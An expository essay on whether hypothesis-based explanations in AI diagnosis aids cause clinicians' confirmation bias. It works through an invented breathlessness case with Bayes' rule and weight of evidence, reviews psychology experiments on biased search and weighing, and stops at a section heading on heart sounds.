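# Confirmation bias in hypothesis-based AI explanations, and forward reasoning as a remedy

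## AI diagnosis aids and the worry about their explanations

An AI diagnosis aid is a program that takes information about a patient and lists one or more conditions the patient may have, usually with a probability for each. A clinician uses this list to make the diagnosis. The program is sometimes wrong, and a probability alone gives the clinician little to check, so many aids also include an explanation. Some explanations list the evidence for and against each of several candidate diagnoses. Critics of this format fear that clinicians who start from a list of candidates will look for evidence that supports those candidates and overlook other diagnoses. As a remedy, researchers have proposed having clinicians examine the case before they see the AI's conclusion.

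### What an aid takes in and puts out

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI*, built a diagnosis aid for intensive care. It takes a record of 17 vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen saturation, over a patient's first 24 hours in the unit. The program divides that record into seven time windows and computes seven statistics for every sign in each window, which makes 833 numbers per patient. A model that the researchers trained on past intensive-care records then converts these numbers into a risk for each of several diseases, including heart attack, shock and diabetes with complications. The risks need not add up to 100%, because a patient can have several of the diseases at once.

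Other aids start from a picture or a sound. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) uses the running example of an aid that takes a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and its location on the body, then classifies the lesion into one of seven categories, including melanoma. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2025) uses recordings of heart sounds.

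An AI model's input usually contains less information than the case. A doctor can read the physical examination notes, look at a heart tracing and talk to the patient, but the intensive-care model used none of this. One of the 14 clinicians who tried that aid told the researchers that she would not really trust it because she could not diagnose from vital signs without the patient's context. The raw case is everything the clinician can inspect without the AI's conclusions, whether or not the model used it.

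### From findings to a diagnosis

Doctors usually begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions they think could explain a patient's findings. They add, remove or reorder conditions as new findings come in.

This kind of inference is called abduction, or inference to the best explanation, which means reasoning from an observation to the hypothesis that would best account for it. Miller, following the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, breaks it into five steps: a person observes something puzzling, generates hypotheses about its cause, looks for evidence that bears on their plausibility, adopts the one that fits best, and reopens the question when new evidence turns up. Unlike a valid deduction, an abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The best available explanation of a symptom may be false, and the true one may not have been among the hypotheses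 considered.

The hypothetico-deductive method adds a test. Wang and colleagues trace the method to Karl Popper and give four steps: notice a problem, form a hypothesis from the observations, deduce what else should be true if it holds, and look for observations that could falsify it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia reasons that an X-ray should show a shadow on the lung, orders the X-ray, and considers pneumonia less likely if the lung is clear. The method depends on the last step, which a doctor skips if she looks only for findings that agree with her hypothesis.

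### An invented case

A single example makes these ideas easier to compare. A patient comes to hospital short of breath. The doctor considers four possibilities: pneumonia (a lung infection), heart failure (the heart pumps too weakly and fluid backs up into the lungs), pulmonary embolism (a clot blocks an artery in the lung), and anything else. The doctor then learns that the patient has sharp pain when breathing and a clear chest X-ray. All the numbers in the table are invented.

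| Condition | Prior probability | Probability of sharp pain under the condition | Probability of a clear X-ray under the condition | Product of the three | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02500 | 24% |
| Heart failure | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00225 | 2% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.07200 | 69% |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00500 | 5% |
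| Sum | 1.00 | | | 0.10425 | 100% |

The prior is the probability of each condition before the two findings, and the posterior is its probability after them. Bayes' rule connects the two. For each condition, one multiplies the prior by the probability of the findings under that condition, and then divides by the sum of these products over all the conditions:

P(condition | pain, clear X-ray) = P(condition) × P(pain | condition) × P(clear X-ray | condition) ÷ 0.10425

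For pulmonary embolism this gives 0.072 ÷ 0.10425, or about 69%, and for pneumonia 0.025 ÷ 0.10425, or about 24%.

The order of the findings doesn't change the final probabilities, but it considerably affects what a doctor believes along the way. After the pain alone, pneumonia is at 68% and pulmonary embolism at 25%. The clear X-ray then reverses the ranking, because it is eight times as likely with an embolism as with pneumonia.

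Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the findings are independent given the condition, meaning that once the condition is known, the pain provides no further information about the X-ray. Real findings often aren't independent in this way. Doctors expect the two components of blood pressure to move together, for example, and one clinician in the intensive-care study objected when the display showed them pushing the predicted risk of a heart attack in opposite directions.

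### Three ways to present the same answer

Suppose an aid computes exactly the posteriors in the table. It could show the doctor only "pulmonary embolism, 69%". A label with a probability is the basic output of an ordinary classifier. The doctor can compare it with her own opinion, but if the two differ, she has nothing to examine except the program's general record of accuracy.

An ordinary classifier may also show which inputs drove the label. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how far it pushed the model towards a given output. SHAP, the attribution method that Wang and colleagues used, averages the change that a finding makes to the output over every order in which the findings could be added. In the invented case, the probability of pulmonary embolism starts at the prior of 15%. If the pain is added first, it raises the probability to 25%, and the X-ray then raises it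 to 69%. If the X-ray is added first, it raises the probability to 50%, and the pain adds the last 19 points. The averages are about 14 points for the pain and 40 for the X-ray, which add to the initial 15 to give 69. On images, designers draw these scores as a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the most influence.

Such a display explains the label but omits that pneumonia still has a probability of 24% and that the pain is also evidence for pneumonia. The doctor may also have to interpret the display, because a highlighted region is not in itself a medical reason. *Diagrammatization* (2023), an earlier draft of the study of heart sounds, criticises many visual explanations for this and instead proposes diagrams that relate the recording to diagnostic hypotheses.

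A hypothesis-based explanation names one or more candidate answers and shows the evidence for or against each. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) frames the underlying question as how much the evidence counts for or against the hypothesis. To answer it, one compares how probable a finding is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. A clear X-ray has probability 0.10 under pneumonia and 0.38 under the other three conditions together, weighted by their priors, so it is evidence against pneumonia. By the same comparison, the pain is evidence for pneumonia. Both findings are evidence for pulmonary embolism and against heart failure, while the X-ray is evidence for "other" and the pain is evidence against it. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is called the weight of evidence, and some tools use it to score each finding.

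Miller's sketch of an interface for diagnosing skin lesions has this form. The interface narrows seven diagnoses to three and lets the doctor open any of them. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's colour, its position on the back, the scarring and the occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and the asymmetric shape, the itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool with a similar design.

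The formats also differ in what they explain. Miller points out that a doctor using a decision aid has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and why the program gave its output. Evidence for and against each condition helps with the diagnosis, which is the doctor's actual job, whereas a feature attribution explains the program's behaviour. The worry about fixation has to be weighed against this advantage.

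The formats can overlap. The intensive-care aid showed predicted risks for several diseases along with the vital signs behind them. An aid that shows attributions for several rival diagnoses side by side is close to giving a hypothesis-based explanation. Conversely, an explanation can name a hypothesis and list only the evidence that supports it. *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction* (2025) gives such explanations at most 3 points out of 10 for completeness of evidence. The reason given is that a list of supporting factors invites intuitive judgement, but the paper's grading scheme does not test this.

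### The worry and its three parts

Confirmation bias is seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence in a way that favours a hypothesis one already holds or has been given. Fixation is staying with one hypothesis, or a few, without considering others that fit the evidence. Confirmation bias can lead to fixation. Suppose the invented patient's X-ray is not back yet, and the aid ranks pneumonia first, with the sharp pain as supporting evidence. The doctor asks about fever and cough, which would fit pneumonia, but not about a swollen leg, which would suggest a clot. When the X-ray comes back clear, she decides that it is too early for the infection to show.

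Fixation is a fault in the reasoning process, but it does not always produce a wrong diagnosis. Among patients with both findings, a doctor who fixates on pulmonary embolism will be right about 69 of every 100 and wrong about the other 31, most of whom have pneumonia.

Wang and colleagues feared that a badly designed explanation would make this pattern worse. They argued that a doctor who sees the diagnosis first will work backwards from it to findings that match, so they recommended showing the findings first. In their sessions, clinicians thought aloud while diagnosing one or two patients each. Most chose not to look at the AI's diagnosis at the start, and one explained that he wanted an idea of his "own differentials first". Only one participant did start with the AI's predicted risks, on his second case, after the aid had been accurate on his first, and he got the diagnosis wrong. One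 doctor's error on one patient, with no comparison group, is weak evidence that seeing the diagnosis first causes a biased search for evidence. He may instead have trusted the aid too much because it had just been right.

Miller also worries about fixation, but he suspects that it comes from single recommendations and from lists of probabilities, since users may settle on whichever option scores highest. He thinks that showing an unranked set of likely options, with evidence for and against each, is a way to reduce fixation. Two of the main statements of the worry therefore conflict on whether presenting hypotheses causes fixation or helps reduce it, so it is useful to split the claim into separate theses.

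1. The listing thesis: hypothesis-based explanations cause users to fixate on the hypotheses listed.
2. The classifier thesis: ordinary classifiers cause fixation as well, on the label they output.
3. The case-first thesis: users who examine the raw case before they see the AI's output fixate less than users who see the output from the start.

Each of these theses can be true without the others. If it is the worked-out evidence beside a candidate diagnosis that captures a doctor's attention, the listing thesis could hold even though a bare label does no harm, because a doctor who sees only a label has nothing to dwell on and goes back to the chart. Miller holds nearly the opposite, that a lone label narrows the doctor's view and a list with counter-evidence widens it. The case-first thesis could be true even if AI displays cause no fixation, since doctors also pick up hypotheses from referral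 letters and colleagues, and a careful look at the findings might make them less fixed on those.

The case-first thesis also would not follow if both of the others were true. A doctor who examines the case alone forms her own first guess, and she may defend it as stubbornly as one that came from a machine. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms, describes how users often arrive with an assumption, can become more confident when advice agrees with it even though other explanations remain plausible, and may discount advice that contradicts it. In the invented case, a doctor who knows only about the pain is right to put pneumonia first, at 68%. If she still defends pneumonia after the clear X-ray and an AI output that favours an embolism, she is fixated on a hypothesis that came from her own early look at the case.

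## What confirmation bias is and how it differs from anchoring and automation bias

Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for several ways of favoring a belief one already holds. A doctor who still diagnoses pneumonia after a clear X-ray may have asked only questions likely to support that diagnosis, given the X-ray too little weight, or taken an unclear finding as a sign of infection. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, adds that people usually do these things without noticing. The biased doctor thinks she is examining the patient fairly, unlike a lawyer who knowingly collects evidence for one side.

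People show confirmation bias when they want to protect a belief, but Nickerson also reviews experiments in which people favoured a hypothesis they had no stake in. The bias could therefore affect doctors who use AI aids, even though they usually have no reason to want a program's suggestion to be true.

### Selective search

Selective search means choosing what to find out in a way that favours one hypothesis. In *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981) studied it with a puzzle that reused a 1979 design. Students imagined that they had found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle on the seabed. They had to decide whether it came from Coral Island or Shell Island, which had exported about the same number of pots. Each student could uncover two of four figures: for each island, the percentage of pots with wide mouths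 and the percentage with curved handles.

The only useful choice is to compare the two islands on the same feature. For the first pot, 61% of Coral's pots and 66% of Shell's had wide mouths, so the wide mouth was slight evidence for Shell. A student who uncovered both of Coral's figures saw 61% and 52%, which look like support for Coral but can't show which island is more likely without the figures for Shell.

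In the control group of 87 students, 80% chose a worthless pair for the first pot and 67% still did so for the fourth, although they learned after each pot whether they had named the right island. Lucky answers reinforced the habit, as all 41 students who had got the third pot right from a worthless pair chose a worthless pair again. Students in another group had to uncover a third figure each time, so everyone saw one proper comparison. The share of that group who chose a useful pair rose from 26% to 71%.

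Doherty and colleagues call this mistake pseudodiagnosticity. They suspect that people find it easier to think about two findings under one hypothesis than about one finding under two. The 67% includes students who took one figure from each island but about different features, so it somewhat overstates how many looked at only one island. The students began without favouring either hypothesis, so the experiment is clearer evidence of a failure to compare hypotheses than of a preference for one.

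The invented case contains the same trap. The sharp pain has probability 0.50 under pneumonia. Its probability under the other three conditions together, weighted by their priors, is:

P(pain | not pneumonia) = (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.20) ÷ 0.50 = 0.23

The pain therefore favours pneumonia over all the other diagnoses combined by 0.50 ÷ 0.23, or about 2.2:1. But the probability of the pain under pulmonary embolism is 0.60, so the pain favours embolism over pneumonia by 0.60 ÷ 0.50, or 1.2:1. Both hold because the other diagnoses consist mostly of heart failure, which rarely causes this pain. Learning of the pain raises the probability of pneumonia from 50% to 68% but lowers its odds against embolism from 3.3:1 to 2.8:1.

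A doctor who asks only whether the pain fits pneumonia finds that it does, since half of all pneumonia patients have it. She never learns that the pain is slightly more common among embolism patients. She is still right to rank pneumonia first at this point, but she has missed a reason to check the patient's legs for signs of a clot.

### Selective weighing

Even a doctor who has collected evidence on both sides can give too much weight to evidence for the side she favors. In the best-known experiment on this, Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it in 1979. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the procedure and repeat it. Each student read two made-up studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not, along with criticisms of both. They then rated how well the researchers had carried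 out each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. On average, supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3.

Both groups also reported that they had moved further towards their own side, and Lord and his colleagues concluded that mixed evidence makes opposing groups disagree more. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern of ratings among 118 people online, but they reject this conclusion. Everyone in the 1979 experiment read both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people received for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, likewise found that real polarisation occurs, but infrequently. People can evidently rate unwelcome evidence lower and still shift their views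 in response to it. A doctor with this bias would probably become less sure of pneumonia after a clear X-ray, but not by as much as she should.

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and then judged them to be weaker.

Extra scrutiny is sometimes justified. If a blood test suggests that a patient is close to death, but the patient is sitting up and chatting, the laboratory has probably made a mistake and the doctor should repeat the test. Her scrutiny becomes a bias when she doubts the result more than her other evidence warrants, or when she would have accepted an equally doubtful result that fit what she already believed.

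### Reading ambiguous evidence as support

Some findings can support more than one explanation. A doctor who expects pneumonia may see a faint haze on an X-ray as infection, while one who expects heart failure may see it as fluid. Nickerson cites research by Deanna Kuhn in which children and young adults interpreted identical evidence differently depending on whether they favoured the theory in question.

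The weight of evidence is positive when a finding supports a hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. Selective weighing makes the size of this weight too large or too small, whereas biased reading changes its sign or treats a neutral finding as evidence for or against the hypothesis.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) measured the two separately. Its 24 participants, all employees of a research company, judged three possible causes of the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds, scored each item from −2 to +2 for each cause, and stated their confidence in each cause after every round. Participants who were more confident in a cause gave higher scores to the next round's evidence about it. The correlation was 0.39, excluding reversals, where a participant scored supporting evidence as opposing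 a cause or opposing evidence as supporting it. Participants did this only 14 times out of a possible 984. They also scored neutral items as evidence for or against a cause 247 times out of 3,336, but the researchers found no clear tendency to do so in favour of the preferred cause.

The bias in this experiment was therefore mainly in how participants weighed the evidence. However, the researchers had discarded any item if they disagreed about which way it pointed, which left little ambiguous evidence. Medical images and patients' descriptions of their symptoms leave much more room for biased interpretation.

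### Why testing what one expects is often sound

Testing a hypothesis by checking cases where it predicts something will be found is not in itself a bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) call this the positive test strategy in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They argue that much of what psychologists had labelled confirmation bias is this strategy, and that it is often a good way to discover that a hypothesis is wrong.

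The standard evidence against the strategy came from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and they tried to discover it by proposing other triples and hearing whether those fitted. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and proposed triples such as 6, 8, 10. The answer was always yes, and they grew confident. The actual rule was "any increasing numbers", so every triple that fitted their guess also fitted the rule. Only a triple that did not fit their guess, such as 2, 4, 7, could have revealed the mistake.

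Klayman and Ha point out that the strategy fails here because every sequence that fits the guess also fits the true rule. If the true rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have exposed the error. They also show that positive tests are more likely to expose an error when what one is looking for is uncommon and the hypothesis predicts it about as often as it occurs.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and that a doctor's rule for spotting clots picks out 100 patients, of whom 60 have one. The rule makes 40 mistakes among the 100 patients it picks out and 40 among the 900 it leaves out. If the doctor scans a patient whom the rule picks out, which is a positive test, she has a 40% chance of finding a mistake. If she scans one of the others, her chance is about 4%. In general, where p is the share of patients who have the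 condition and the rule picks out the same share:

chance of an error among those picked out = chance of an error among the rest × (1 − p) ÷ p

When p is 0.10, the multiplier is 9. Positive tests have the advantage whenever p is below one half, as it is for most diseases. A doctor may still have good reason to examine patients the rule leaves out. Klayman and Ha give the example of a serious infectious disease, where missing a case does more harm than treating a healthy person.

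The strategy also fails when a question gets the same answer whether or not the hypothesis is true. In experiments that Klayman and Ha review, people trying to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask what they would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer this in much the same way. Asking a breathless patient whether she feels tired has the same weakness, since she probably feels tired whatever is causing the breathlessness.

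A chest X-ray is a much better positive test for pneumonia, because a clear X-ray is strong evidence against it. A doctor shows confirmation bias if she avoids such tests in favour of uninformative ones, or if she explains away the result.

### Psychiatrists with a wrong first diagnosis

*Confirmation bias* (Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues, 2011) tested how clinicians search for information once they have settled on the wrong diagnosis. The researchers gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a short description of a 65-year-old man who had been sad for some time and had come to hospital after an overdose of sleeping pills, and asked them to choose between severe depression and Alzheimer's disease. The correct answer was Alzheimer's, but the description was written to suggest depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists chose it.

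Each participant then saw 12 summaries of further information, six pointing to each diagnosis, and could ask for the full text of any item. The summaries were equally strong on both sides, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression, so a psychiatrist who read enough of them could discover the mistake. The researchers classed a search as confirmatory if it included at least one more item for the preliminary diagnosis than against it. The table gives the results for the psychiatrists, with the numbers of wrong diagnoses calculated from the published percentages.

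| Items the psychiatrist asked for | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| More for the preliminary diagnosis than against it | 10 (13%) | 7 (70%) |
| Equal numbers | 32 (43%) | 15 (47%) |
| More against it than for it | 33 (44%) | 9 (27%) |
| All | 75 | 31 (41%) |

Confirmatory search was uncommon, even by this undemanding definition. On average, psychiatrists asked for 4.6 items against their preliminary diagnosis and 3.8 for it. A quarter of the students searched in a confirmatory way, and less experienced psychiatrists did so more often than their senior colleagues. Across both groups, the odds of a correct final diagnosis were about seven times as high for participants who looked mainly for evidence against their first choice as for those who looked mainly for evidence supporting it. Misdiagnosis also affected treatment. Of the 44 psychiatrists who reached the right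 diagnosis, 41 recommended a dementia drug, while none of the 31 who got it wrong did.

The experiment does not show whether the biased search caused the errors. Participants chose how to search, so knowing less about dementia may have led some psychiatrists both to search narrowly and to misjudge what they read. The design also favored participants who doubted their first diagnosis, because nearly everyone's was wrong. Mendel and colleagues note that the same doubt could lead a doctor to abandon a correct one. And because participants chose between two stated diagnoses, the experiment could not measure whether psychiatrists overlook a diagnosis that nobody has mentioned, which is what critics of hypothesis-based explanations fear.

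### Anchoring, automation bias and premature closure

Confirmation bias is one of several reasons a doctor might stay with an early answer. Another is anchoring, in which a value or answer seen early pulls the final judgement towards it, whatever evidence the person seeks afterwards. An anchored doctor may look at all the evidence and understand it, but still adjust her estimate too little. After the clear X-ray, her probability for pneumonia should fall from 68% to 24%, but she might lower it only to 45%.

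Automation bias means accepting a machine's output because a machine produced it. Monash University's *The Idiom’s Guide to Cognitive Bias in Diagnosis* defines premature closure as failing to seek more information or consider reasonable alternatives after making an initial diagnosis.

Medical writers do not always distinguish these biases. Monash University defines anchoring as sticking with an early hypothesis despite information that refutes it, and treats this as a kind of confirmation bias. The narrower definition above is more useful for experiments because it leads to different predictions. The table applies the four definitions to a doctor who has settled on pneumonia. In the row for automation bias, she settled on it because an AI suggested it.

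| Bias | More evidence is available | The AI contradicts her | The advice comes from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | She picks out what fits pneumonia and discounts the rest | She looks for faults in the AI's evidence and keeps her diagnosis | She discounts a colleague who disagrees in the same way |
| Anchoring | She takes it in but changes her estimate too little | She moves only part of the way towards the AI's answer | An early answer from a colleague pulls her just as much |
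| Automation bias | She gives it little weight unless the AI's output changes | She drops pneumonia and accepts the AI's new answer | She defers less, or not at all |
| Premature closure | She does not look at it | She ignores the AI's answer unless someone makes her consider it | She ignores a colleague's late suggestion too |

These biases can occur together. A doctor might accept the AI's answer because a machine produced it (automation bias), and then look only for findings that support it (confirmation bias).

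Showing a doctor a finding directly can help distinguish premature closure from confirmation bias. Offering her a report may not, because a doctor with either might leave it unopened. When a nurse shows her the patient's swollen leg, a doctor who had only stopped looking will probably change her mind, while a doctor with confirmation bias will probably look for another explanation of the swelling.

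Automation bias is harder to establish than the table suggests, because following a machine can be sensible. A doctor who is right in 70% of similar cases will often do well to defer to an aid that is right in 90%. To show automation bias, an experimenter could give doctors identical advice with the same stated accuracy, telling half that it came from a machine and half that it came from a colleague. If doctors follow the machine more often, the difference is due to the source. If they follow both equally, they may be deferring to good advice, or deferring too much to anyone who seems expert. Monash University uses the term authority bias for assuming that a senior colleague is right when the evidence suggests otherwise.

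Anchoring and biased weighing of evidence can produce the same result. Cheikes and colleagues arranged their evidence about the explosion so that the first two rounds favoured two of the causes, while the full set favoured the third. At the end, participants were still most confident, on average, in one of the early favourites. Anchoring on the first estimate could explain this, but participants also gave too much weight to evidence for the causes they preferred, which could have kept the early favourite ahead on its own. The researchers considered their evidence for anchoring weak, partly because participants may have disagreed with them about which cause the full set supported.

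### Whose hypothesis it is

The psychiatrists in the Alzheimer's experiment chose their own preliminary diagnosis, whereas an AI aid suggests one to the doctor. Confirmation bias can then lead her to reject a correct suggestion because she favours her own diagnosis, or to over-rely on the AI by adopting an incorrect suggestion and looking for evidence to support it. An experiment that measures only over-reliance would miss the cases where she wrongly rejects the AI's suggestion.

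It is unclear whether people defend a machine's hypothesis as strongly as their own. Mendel and colleagues discuss two explanations of confirmation bias that imply different answers. According to dissonance theory, people who have made a decision find evidence against it unpleasant and avoid it. A doctor should then be more biased towards a diagnosis she has committed to than towards one she has just read on a screen. The other explanation is that sticking with a hypothesis takes less mental effort than trying to refute it, which should apply wherever the hypothesis came from. The experiment with the pots somewhat supports the effort explanation, since the researchers supplied both hypotheses and most students still failed to compare them. But it did not test whether people favour a hypothesis that a machine recommends.

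An experimenter can find out whose hypothesis a doctor is pursuing by asking her for a provisional judgement, which she records before seeing the AI's output. If she wrote "pneumonia" before the AI suggested it, the AI did not give her the idea, although seeing the same answer from the AI may have made her more confident. If she wrote "pulmonary embolism" and began asking about fever and cough only after the AI suggested pneumonia, the output probably changed her search. But if dissonance theory is right, writing an answer down may commit her to it and make her more inclined to defend it.

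### Why a wrong answer does not reveal the bias

Suppose a diagnostic aid's only input is the patient's pain, and it displays "pneumonia, 68%". The X-ray is clear, and the patient has an embolism. Five doctors all record pneumonia, but for different reasons. The first asked only about fever and cough and dismissed the X-ray. The second took the X-ray seriously but lowered her estimate only to 45%, which left pneumonia just ahead. The third accepted the program's answer because it came from a program. The fourth never opened the X-ray report. The fifth had to decide before the X-ray was ready and chose the most probable condition, which was a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

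The psychiatrists' final diagnoses did not reliably show whether they had searched in a confirmatory way. Of the 31 who reached the wrong diagnosis, 24 had not searched this way, and 3 of the 10 psychiatrists who had searched this way reached the right one. An experiment on AI explanations that reports only how often doctors were right therefore cannot show that an explanation caused confirmation bias. Researchers would also need to record which findings the doctors looked at and how much weight they gave each, and compare the results with those of doctors who worked on the same cases without the explanation.

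## How hypothesis-based explanations are built

A hypothesis-based explanation requires a list of hypotheses, a way to score how well the findings fit each one, and a decision about what to show the user. Weight of evidence is one scoring method. DiagramNet, Lim and colleagues' program for heart sounds, compares a recording with the pattern that each diagnosis predicts. Miller's proposal, Evaluative AI, is mainly about what the user sees and who chooses the hypotheses.

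### Adding up the weight of evidence

For a finding e and a hypothesis h, the weight of evidence is:

weight = log[P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h)]

"Not h" means all the other hypotheses on the list taken together. The weight is useful because it connects what a doctor believed before the finding to what she should believe after it. Bayes' rule, written for h and for "not h" and then divided, gives:

P(h | e) ÷ P(not h | e) = [P(h) ÷ P(not h)] × [P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h)]

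The left side is the odds of the hypothesis after the finding, and the first bracket on the right is the odds before it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the new log odds are the prior log odds plus the weight.

In the invented case, pneumonia starts at 50%. Its odds are even, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. In natural logarithms, the two findings then contribute:

- sharp pain: ln(0.50 ÷ 0.23) = +0.78
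- clear X-ray, given the pain: ln(0.10 ÷ 0.69) = −1.93

The total is −1.15, which corresponds to odds of about 0.32 to 1, or a probability of 24%, the same as in the original table.

The 0.69 is the proportion of patients with a clear X-ray among those who have sharp pain but not pneumonia. This is the relevant group because the doctor already knows that this patient has sharp pain. Most patients in the group have an embolism, which usually leaves the X-ray clear. Among all patients without pneumonia, only 38% have a clear X-ray. A program that used 38% would give the X-ray a weight of −1.34 and put the probability of pneumonia at 36%, which is too high.

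The weight of a finding therefore depends on what the doctor already knew. If the X-ray comes first, it contributes −1.34 and the pain then adds only +0.18, because a clear X-ray makes embolism the main rival and embolism causes the same pain. The total is still −1.15. The next table shows the same calculation for every condition, with the pain first. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

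| Condition | Prior log odds | Weight of the pain | Weight of the clear X-ray, given the pain | Posterior log odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.00 | +0.78 | −1.93 | −1.15 | 24% |
| Heart failure | −0.85 | −2.30 | −0.66 | −3.81 | 2% |
| Pulmonary embolism | −1.73 | +0.62 | +1.92 | +0.80 | 69% |
| Other | −2.94 | −0.63 | +0.58 | −2.99 | 5% |

A doctor could easily misread these weights if a tool showed them side by side. The pain has a larger weight for pneumonia (+0.78) than for embolism (+0.62), although it is slightly more common with embolism. The weights are on different scales because each compares its own diagnosis with everything else. To choose between the two diagnoses, the doctor needs a direct comparison, ln(0.50 ÷ 0.60) = −0.18, which counts slightly against pneumonia.

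The priors also matter. The two findings together have a weight of −0.04 for "other" and −1.15 for pneumonia, so a display of weights alone would rank "other" higher, even though pneumonia is almost five times as probable.

### From tables to images

A real tool has to estimate its probabilities from data. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built one that classifies house prices as low, medium or high. They trained the model on 80% of 1,920 houses, which were split equally among the three classes. It uses six features, including the house's age and location. For each class, the model fits a bell curve to each feature. The height of the low-price curve at a given age measures how typical that age is of low-price houses, and the model compares this height with the figure for the other two classes to calculate the weight of the evidence. The user can select each price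 class in turn and see the evidence for and against it.

Le and colleagues define the total weight for a hypothesis as the sum of one weight per feature, and their model assumes that the features are independent. With three or more hypotheses, the sum is only an approximation, even if the features are independent within each class. In the invented case, adding the separate weights of +0.78 and −1.34 gives 36% for pneumonia instead of 24%. The error disappears when there are only two hypotheses, because "not h" is then a single condition.

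They also point out that the hypothesis with the largest total weight is the most probable one only if all the priors are equal. The priors were equal for their houses because they had balanced the classes. Some diseases are more common than others, so either the doctor using such a tool or the tool itself must account for how common each disease is.

Their model also gives each weight a multiplier that reflects how important the user thinks the feature is. Their example is a photograph of a skin lesion in which dense hair happens to have a high weight. A clinician knows the hair is irrelevant and should set its multiplier to 0.

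The same multiplier can describe a biased doctor. Suppose she favours pneumonia and gives the clear X-ray half its proper weight. Her total is 0.78 − 0.97 = −0.19, which puts the probability of pneumonia at 45%. If she ignores the X-ray, it stays at 68%. The formula is the same whether an expert rightly discounts irrelevant hair or a doctor wrongly discounts an unwelcome X-ray, so showing the evidence does not by itself prevent selective weighing.

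Images present a further difficulty, because a single pixel is not a finding that a doctor can assess. The same research group's *Visual Evaluative AI* solves this by having the program look for concepts, which are visual patterns such as irregular streaks or a bluish-white veil over a lesion. The tool works in four steps:

1. An image-recognition network converts the photograph into a long list of numbers.
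2. A second program reduces these numbers to a score for each of a few concepts.
3. The user selects one of seven skin diagnoses.
4. The tool calculates how much each concept counts for or against that diagnosis.

The researchers obtained the concepts in two ways. In one version, the program finds recurring patterns by itself and numbers them "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on. The user sees each pattern marked on the patient's photograph and on five others, and has to work out what it is. This leaves room for bias, since a user who expects melanoma may interpret an unnamed pattern as a sign of it. The other version uses 12 named concepts. The program learned to recognise each from 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not, all from a different collection. The names make the evidence easier to check, but a user may not realise when the program mislabels a pattern.

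Replacing the network's usual final stage with weights of evidence had little effect on accuracy. The researchers tested the models on 140 photographs, 20 for each diagnosis, and reported F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms. With one network, the original classifier scored 80.3 out of 100, the version with eight unnamed concepts scored 80.6, and the version with named concepts scored 79.5. With another network, using named concepts reduced the score from 77.1 to 73.1.

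*Visual Evaluative AI* treats these scores as a sign that the evidence is accurate, but they support this only indirectly. A model can reach the right diagnosis with some wrong weights, because an error in favour of melanoma can cancel an error against it. A doctor who reads the weights one at a time would still be misled. The researchers left evaluation by skin specialists to future work.

### What happens when the right diagnosis is missing

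Le and colleagues illustrate "not h" with a doctor who considers Covid, influenza and pneumonia. For her, "not Covid" means influenza or pneumonia, because the calculation assumes that one of the three is true.

This assumption can make the evidence misleading. Suppose the designers of the aid in the invented case included only pneumonia and heart failure. The prior odds of pneumonia are then 5 to 3, or log odds of +0.51. The pain now has a weight of ln(0.50 ÷ 0.05) = +2.30, because heart failure rarely causes it. The clear X-ray has a weight of only ln(0.10 ÷ 0.15) = −0.41, because it is unusual in heart failure too. The total is about 2.4, so the aid gives pneumonia a probability of 92%.

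Removing embolism and "other" from the list raised the probability of pneumonia from 24% to 92% and made strong evidence against it look weak, even though the patient's findings and their probabilities under pneumonia stayed the same. An unbiased doctor who examined everything on this display would still be too confident in pneumonia.

A clear X-ray is unlikely under both of the listed conditions, at 10% and 15%, which is a clue that the list is missing a condition. The clue is lost in the weight of evidence, which depends only on the ratio of these probabilities. Probabilities of 60% and 90% would give the same ratio, even though the finding would then be likely under both conditions. Designers could restore the clue by also displaying how probable each finding is under each hypothesis.

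### Fitting shapes to a heart sound

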